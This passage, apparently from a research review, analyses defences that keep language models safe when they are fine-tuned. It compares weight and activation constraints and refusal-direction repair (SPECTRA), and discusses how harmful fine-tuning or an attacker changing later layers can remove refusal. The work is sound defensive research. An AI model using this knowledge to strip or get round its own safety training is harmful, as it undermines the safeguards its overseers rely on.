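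That is right for a single layer but not for a whole model. With the prompt fixed, a layer's input can change only because fine-tuning changed weights in an earlier layer. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at all token positions after layer $\ell$, let $L_\ell$ be the most by which that layer can amplify a change in its input, and let $K_\ell$ limit how strongly its output responds to a change in its own weights. Then

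$$\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert \le L_\ell\,\lVert\Delta h_{\ell-1}\rVert + K_\ell\,\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert$$

If the vectors that represent the tokens stay fixed, $\Delta h_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives

$$\lVert\Delta h_n\rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} K_\ell\,\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert \prod_{j=\ell+1}^{n} L_j$$

A tight enough limit on every weight therefore also limits every activation. If no weight changes, no activation changes.

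The claim that a weight constraint is insufficient on its own holds for partial constraints like CWAC's. CWAC restricts only the down matrices in some layers, so changes in attention modules and in the other MLP matrices can still shift the activations. If every trainable matrix instead satisfied $\Delta W X = 0$ exactly for its original inputs $X$ on a set of prompts, the first layer's output on those prompts would stay the same. The second layer would then receive its original inputs and produce its original output, and so on through the model, so no activation constraint would be necessary for those prompts.

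In practice, even a limit on all the weights may be too loose to keep a model safe. If each layer can amplify a change by 20%, a change in the first of 32 layers can grow about 285-fold by the last. A limit strict enough to guarantee safety might then prevent the model from learning anything. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested a looser limit by training a model on harmful examples while strictly restricting the total distance of its weights from the aligned ones. Between training steps 60 and 600, harmful answers increased sharply although the distance hardly changed. Harmful behavior also returned in separate tests that constrained gradient direction or internal representations, so constraining activations directly can fail too. These tests don't show whether combining the constraints would work.

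The argument against activation constraints is stronger. Holding activations steady on a chosen set of harmful prompts doesn't determine how the model will respond, after its weights change, to a prompt that produces different activations. CWAC's penalty is even narrower because it covers only 100 features.

Peng and colleagues also tested each constraint separately. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the three tasks.

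| Model | No defense | Weight constraint only | Activation constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

These averages come from the published scores for each task. The published average for the weight constraint in Llama-2 is 17.8, but the three task scores average 14.5, so adding the second constraint to that model helps less than the published average implies.

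The weight constraint alone prevented at least about two thirds of the unsafe answers in every model. Adding the activation constraint helped considerably in Llama-3 and Gemma. In Mistral, it made the model less safe on all three tasks, though average task accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. Across all models and tasks, the weight constraint alone gave fewer unsafe answers than both constraints together in 5 of 12 comparisons. These results don't support the conclusion that coupling is necessary. The two constraints often complement each other, but one can also interfere with the other.

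### Using activations to choose the weights

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* proposes GuardSpace, which uses activations only to decide how the weights may change. It freezes the components of the weights that it labels safety-relevant and trains the rest. Like CWAC, it also projects updates so that they barely affect the model's response to harmful inputs. It has no separate penalty on activations. The layer-by-layer argument implies that it wouldn't need one for the prompts used to build the projector, if the projection is exact and covers every matrix that training changes. The model's responses to harmful prompts with different activations could still change.

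Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair a model after fine-tuning. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original aligned model and writes it into one layer of the fine-tuned model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

The projector $\Pi$ keeps the output directions that are strongest on harmful prompts, which Chhabra and colleagues find much as ActSVD does. If the old output was $h$, the new one is

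$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

The edit therefore amplifies what the layer already writes along the refusal direction within the selected subspace. If the layer writes nothing there, the edit does nothing, so SPECTRA works only if fine-tuning has left some of that output in place.

Chhabra and colleagues applied this repair to five publicly available versions of Llama-2 and Gemma-2 for medicine, law or finance. In the Gemma finance model, harmful answers to requests about finance fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, and the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 66% to 1%. In the Llama finance model, the drops were smaller, from 8.5% to 7.1% and from 62% to 47%. Mistaken refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in any model. However, four of the five models had complied with at most 1% of plain harmful requests before the repair, so most of the improvement was on jailbreaks and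 specialized requests. The repair may not be enough for models with worse damage. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back to the activations of a Llama model trained on harmful examples, refusal recovered to only 37%.

The projector is also much broader than "low-rank" suggests. For Llama it keeps between 2,096 and 3,096 of 4,096 directions, so even a random direction would have at least half its squared length inside the subspace. SPECTRA's success is stronger evidence for the refusal direction than for a small safety subspace.

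The study also directly measured the two terms in CWAC's argument. At layer 13 of the medical Llama model, the attention and MLP modules wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction on harmful prompts than in the original model. This loss came almost entirely from changes in the inputs the layer received from earlier layers, rather than from changes in its own weights. Freezing only layer 13 would therefore have prevented almost none of the loss, even if an activation method had correctly identified that layer as the place to measure refusal.

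Fine-tuning can also change the location that a method reports. The usual selection procedure placed Gemma's refusal direction at layer 31 before medical fine-tuning and at layer 21 after it. In the Llama models, the direction moved by one or two layers and to an earlier token position. But the original model's direction remained useful in the medical Llama model. In an early version of the repair, adding it at the new layer lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 31% to 4%, while adding the fine-tuned model's own direction lowered it only to 25%.

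### A defense that constrains activations alone

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* tests an activation constraint on three guard models. During fine-tuning on 2,000 Alpaca examples, the constraint penalizes movement within a safety subspace by activations on harmful and benign prompts. The penalty is larger along directions where activations are large, and it increases when the task and safety gradients conflict.

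| Guard model | Refusal: original → fine-tuned → with penalty | Movement in the subspace: fine-tuned → with penalty | Class separation: original → fine-tuned → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% → 75% | 48.6 → 30.4 | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% → 15% → 25% | 46.0 → 38.0 | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% → 20% | 17.2 → 17.2 | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 |

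Class separation is the distance between average activations on harmful and benign prompts, divided by their spread. The study concludes that structural measures such as this and CKA predict safety better than how far activations move. WildGuard fits neither idea well. After ordinary fine-tuning, its activations had moved least and its classes were slightly better separated than before, yet it lost most of its refusals. The penalty then restored some refusals but hardly changed the movement it was meant to limit.

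The refusal figures come from only 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt counts for five percentage points. They also rely on keyword matching, which suits these models poorly because they are designed to classify requests. A larger test of WildGuard, scored by another guard model, found attack success rates of 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after it and 3.6% with the penalty. The penalty seems to help WildGuard, though perhaps not for the proposed reason. Granite Guardian's harmful and benign averages were exactly the same after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had broken down completely or that the measurement had failed.

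### What should a defender protect when estimates disagree?

Suppose a weight-based method and an activation-based method each identify ten directions in the residual stream and have three in common. A defender could protect either set of ten, the three shared directions, or all 17. The right choice depends on why the methods disagree.

Protecting the intersection makes the most sense if the differences are mostly noise, because the three shared directions are then the most reliable and protecting them interferes least with a new task. However, ordinary tasks may also use the shared directions, as Li and colleagues found for the neurons that recurred across datasets. The intersection can also be nearly empty, as it would be for the activation shift and the probe in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

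If the methods have found different steps in one process, the defender needs to protect all the regions they located. To refuse, a model has to recognize harm, carry that information to later layers, and turn it into a refusal. Breaking any one step can end refusal, so protecting only one leaves the others exposed. The results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with this, because harmful training succeeded from the bottom, middle and top of the network. Protecting all the located regions is still enough only if the methods together have found every step that training can break.

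Protecting the union also restricts fine-tuning more than protecting either region alone. Seventeen directions are a small part of a 4,096-dimensional stream, but a long list of neurons can span hundreds of dimensions in each layer. However, the number of protected dimensions is a poor guide to how much protection interferes with learning a new task, because the task may depend heavily on a few of them. CWAC's results for Mistral show that adding a second constraint can even reduce safety.

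If several mechanisms can each produce refusal on their own, protecting the region that one method locates could be enough to guard against accidental damage. It would be a poor defense against an attacker, who can train the model to comply by changing something downstream of that region. Even if three methods all identified the same directions at layer 15, training could still end refusal by changing layer 27.

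When the two methods find different parts of a model, removing those parts can help show why. If removing either one alone ends refusal, both are necessary and the defender should protect both. If refusal ends only when both are removed, they are probably backups for each other. If refusal continues even then, the disagreement was probably noise or concerned something other than refusal.

No published experiment appears to link how much the estimates disagree to whether a defense fails. The closest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who compared the transition depth with the depth at which the original model last writes its refusal direction. The refusal direction was last written deeper than the transition in two models and shallower in two, and the rank correlation between the depths was zero. But in every model, freezing failed to preserve refusal after 100 harmful examples, so the mismatch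 had no difference in outcomes to explain. Outcomes did vary with smaller amounts of harmful data, but those amounts differed between models. Li and colleagues, who measured how poorly safety regions overlap across datasets, leave the connection between overlap and actual safety to future work.

A direct test would first measure how much the weight-based and activation-based estimates overlap. It would then fine-tune copies of the same model, protecting a different region in each: one of the two estimates, their intersection, their union, or a random region of equal size. Labunets found that the wording of refusals in alignment training changes how well a single direction captures refusal, so varying that wording might produce models whose estimates overlap to different degrees. If disagreement between the estimates matters for defense, protecting only one of them should fail at smaller amounts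 of harmful data in the models where they overlap least.
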